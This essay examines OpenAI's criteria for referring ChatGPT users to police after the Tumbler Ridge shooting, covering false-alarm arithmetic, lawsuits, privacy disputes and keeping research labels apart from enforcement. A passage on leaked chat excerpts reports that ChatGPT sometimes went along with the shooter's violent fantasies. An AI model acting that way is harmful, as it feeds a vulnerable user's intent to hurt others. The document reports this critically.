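Suppose the man with the numb hand comes home from a bad meeting and types that he could kill his wife's lawyer. If the software flags the message, a reviewer may read the rest of the chat to judge whether he meant it. That could spare him a visit from the police, but it would also expose what he wrote about his hand and his marriage. OpenAI lets users appeal bans but describes no way to contest a referral to the police, and an appeal would be of little use to him once officers were at his door.

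The wording of OpenAI's threshold has hardly changed. In February 2026 the company described it as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. But its reviewers no longer need a user to have mentioned a target, a means and a time to conclude that such a risk exists. O'Leary wrote that under the revised criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it found it today.

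She said only that the revision had happened in the previous several months, so OpenAI may have loosened its criteria before the shooting. If it did, it could have checked old bans against the new criteria before the shooting too. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon later asked for a similar review. He wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and consider referring it to the RCMP, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told him the work had already begun.

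OpenAI's published figures do not show how many users it refers to the police over violence. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation, 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests from governments. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 content requests and 10 emergency requests for the previous six months, and says OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of those emergency requests. The government requests are cases in which the authorities approached OpenAI, so the public cannot tell even roughly how many warnings a year the looser criteria lead to.

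### How many innocent users an accurate system would flag

Very few ChatGPT users will ever attack anyone, so false alarms are an even bigger problem here than in OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis. Suppose ChatGPT has 800 million users, 100 of whom will attempt a mass attack in the coming year. Suppose also that a classifier flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users over the year. All these numbers except the 800 million are invented.

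The classifier would flag 90 attackers and about 800,000 innocent people, so roughly one flagged user in 8,900 would be an attacker. Staff would have to read the conversations of about 2,200 people a day. The outcome would then depend on how readily staff refer people to the police.

| Reviewers' approach | Attackers referred | Innocent users referred | Referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
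| Strict: refer 50% of flagged attackers and 1 in 10,000 flagged innocent users | 45 | 80 | 36% |
| Moderate: refer 70% and 1 in 1,000 | 63 | 800 | 7% |
| Loose: refer 90% and 1 in 100 | 81 | 8,000 | 1% |

Each step down the table identifies 18 more attackers. For each additional attacker, the first step refers 40 more innocent people to the police, and the second refers 400 more. Whether that is too many depends on how the police respond. Phoning 400 people might be worth it to prevent one massacre, but somebody would probably be injured in 400 armed visits.

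The results are sensitive to the number of attackers. With 1,000 instead of 100, 85% of the strict referrals and 9% of the loose ones would be correct. The example also counts everyone not planning a mass attack as innocent, though some may be threatening a partner, which the police might rightly want to hear about. Even after a correct referral, the police may not find enough evidence to act.

This arithmetic is a strong argument against reporting people automatically, but a much weaker defence of the decision in June 2025, because staff had read the messages by then. If several staff members wanted to call the police, the user was probably far more dangerous than the average person the software flags. How much more dangerous depends on how often reviewers had argued over other accounts whose owners then harmed no one. OpenAI could publish that figure without identifying anyone.

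### The case for reporting more and the case against

Solomon said Canadians expect AI companies to pass on credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, asked in September for a change to the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

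By November 2026, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits from victims' families, survivors, the province and the local school district. California courts require psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted rather like a therapist for some users, including the shooter (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist and that it had no duty to warn anyone. It also argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations as it protects books and video games. The First Amendment argument seems more relevant to what ChatGPT wrote than to what employees should do after reading a threat.

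Stacey's comparison is fair regarding the danger, since a therapist and a reviewer can both learn of a threat that nobody else has heard. But the law protects the confidentiality of what patients tell a therapist, and chatbot users don't have that protection. If courts applied only the therapist's duty to warn to chatbot companies, the companies would have to report threats but would have no matching duty to keep users' other conversations confidential.

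The law professor Michael Geist opposes a lower threshold. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have been better than a ban, but argues that making companies report what users write in private would encourage them to watch everyone more closely. The same standard could then spread to emails, text messages and stored documents. People who are ill, joking or writing fiction would be at risk because their words can look much like a real threat. Futurism adds that someone could impersonate an enemy and type threats so that police raid the enemy's home. It also cites readers who fear that armed officers would make a mental health crisis worse.

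Some supporters of a reporting law share part of this concern. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) argues for a mandatory law but concedes that a police visit can startle people and lead to serious harm. It proposes that experts screen the cases first. It also acknowledges that such a law might not settle cases like Tumbler Ridge, where it may be unclear whether a threat is credible and imminent. The same reviewers would then still make the hardest decisions, and the legal duty would give them a new reason to report when in doubt.

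Geist would start by making companies publish their standards for escalating a case and how many disclosures they make to the police each year. This would barely reduce users' privacy. The figures would be even more useful if they included how many people's chats staff had read and how many referrals the police had found groundless.

### The fight over the shooter's records

After the attack, several outsiders tried to find out what ChatGPT had written to the shooter and how OpenAI had handled her account. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked the company about its policies and practices and its products' interactions with the shooter. According to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026), OpenAI did not comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to supply the information in September.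 OpenAI then asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The commissioner's office (OIPC) announced the challenge on 27 October.

The commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT uses personal data in its replies, and whether that use is appropriate when the replies might influence someone's behaviour. The investigation does not cover the failure to call the police. It uses privacy law as a means of scrutiny, and much of what the commissioner wants would not expose any user. Users' privacy is a poor reason to withhold a company's policies, but a stronger reason to withhold the conversations, which may mention other people.

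The province also asked OpenAI for the chats, and Sharma said in September that the company had refused. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) allows disclosure only under valid legal process or in an emergency, which may explain the refusal. That month, the province announced that it had sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, alleging negligence. OpenAI had argued that the earlier lawsuits belonged in British Columbia, where many witnesses and records are. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that Eby blamed OpenAI for 30 of the lawsuits, saying the company had left mediation.

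The public first learned what was in the chats from excerpts that the magazine Mother Jones published in September and November, drawing on unnamed sources. Its journalist found that ChatGPT had sometimes refused the shooter's requests and at other times had gone along with violent fantasies. OpenAI had disclosed the ban but not these replies, so the leak gave the public new evidence about the product. Because the magazine published only excerpts, readers still had to trust its selection.

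On 3 December, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the chat logs filed in the lawsuits, with publication due on 8 December. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found no compelling reason to keep them all secret, partly because the press had already revealed many of them. She withheld passages about weapons and explosives, as the plaintiffs had asked. She refused their request to remove some sexual content because the lawsuits are partly about how ChatGPT answered a user who had said she was a minor with mental health problems.

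OpenAI had cited the police investigation and the province's privacy law. Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy, that the province opposed it, and that nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. The lack of privacy claims carries less weight than it seems to, because the shooter is dead and anyone she wrote about may not know they appear in the logs. As in the New York Times case, nobody in court represented the people in the conversations. But the argument for disclosure is far stronger here because these chats are central to the lawsuits, while most of the 20 million conversations in the Times case had nothing to do with newspapers.

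Corley also held that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. Some legal commentators had read the Act as protecting chats from civil subpoenas to the provider. Her finding is about what OpenAI proved in this case, so it doesn't settle whether the Act covers chatbots. If other judges rule that it doesn't, a wife's lawyer in a divorce might be able to demand her husband's chats from OpenAI, including any he had deleted from his device.

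### Keeping research apart from enforcement

The system that flagged the shooter's first account was built to find misuse, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) describes, and did not come from a study of users. But OpenAI's researchers also run classifiers on users' conversations, and an enforcement team could find their labels for distress or dependence useful. After another attack, a company that held such labels would struggle to explain why nobody had checked them for the attacker. Solomon's request shows how stored records can lead to new checks on users. Because OpenAI still had the records, people whom staff had already decided not to report would face a second review under looser criteria.

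A credible separation would need at least four things:

- **No lasting link to accounts.** Researchers would delete the link between a label and a user as soon as they had counted each person once. OpenAI's study of emotional use kept such links for up to three months.
- **Separate staff and access.** Enforcement staff could not open research files, and the company would log every attempt.
- **A ban on passing on findings.** The only exception would be a specific threat to someone's life, and the company would publish how often it used the exception. Anthropic's practice of giving its enforcement team aggregated findings from research would not meet this standard.
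- **An outside auditor.** Somebody independent would check the access logs and the exceptions.

Even if the company deleted the research labels, the original conversations would remain on its servers, linked to accounts, and anyone with access could run the research classifier on them again within hours and at little expense. Deleting the labels protects users only if the company also limits how long it keeps the conversations and which classifiers its enforcement staff may run on them.

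Separation also has drawbacks. Researchers could not follow people over time without asking them first, so they would learn less about whether heavy use makes anyone lonelier. They might also see a threat and have no way to trace its author. This second drawback is probably small, because the enforcement software already scans the same conversations and a research sample would rarely include a future attacker.

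The lawsuits could make any such arrangement harder to maintain. If a court holds that OpenAI must act on what it knows about a dangerous user, lawyers may argue that a research label counts as knowledge. The company would then have a reason to send research labels to its reviewers, or to stop labelling users for research. If it stopped, fewer programs would examine people's chats, but the public would also lose figures such as OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning.
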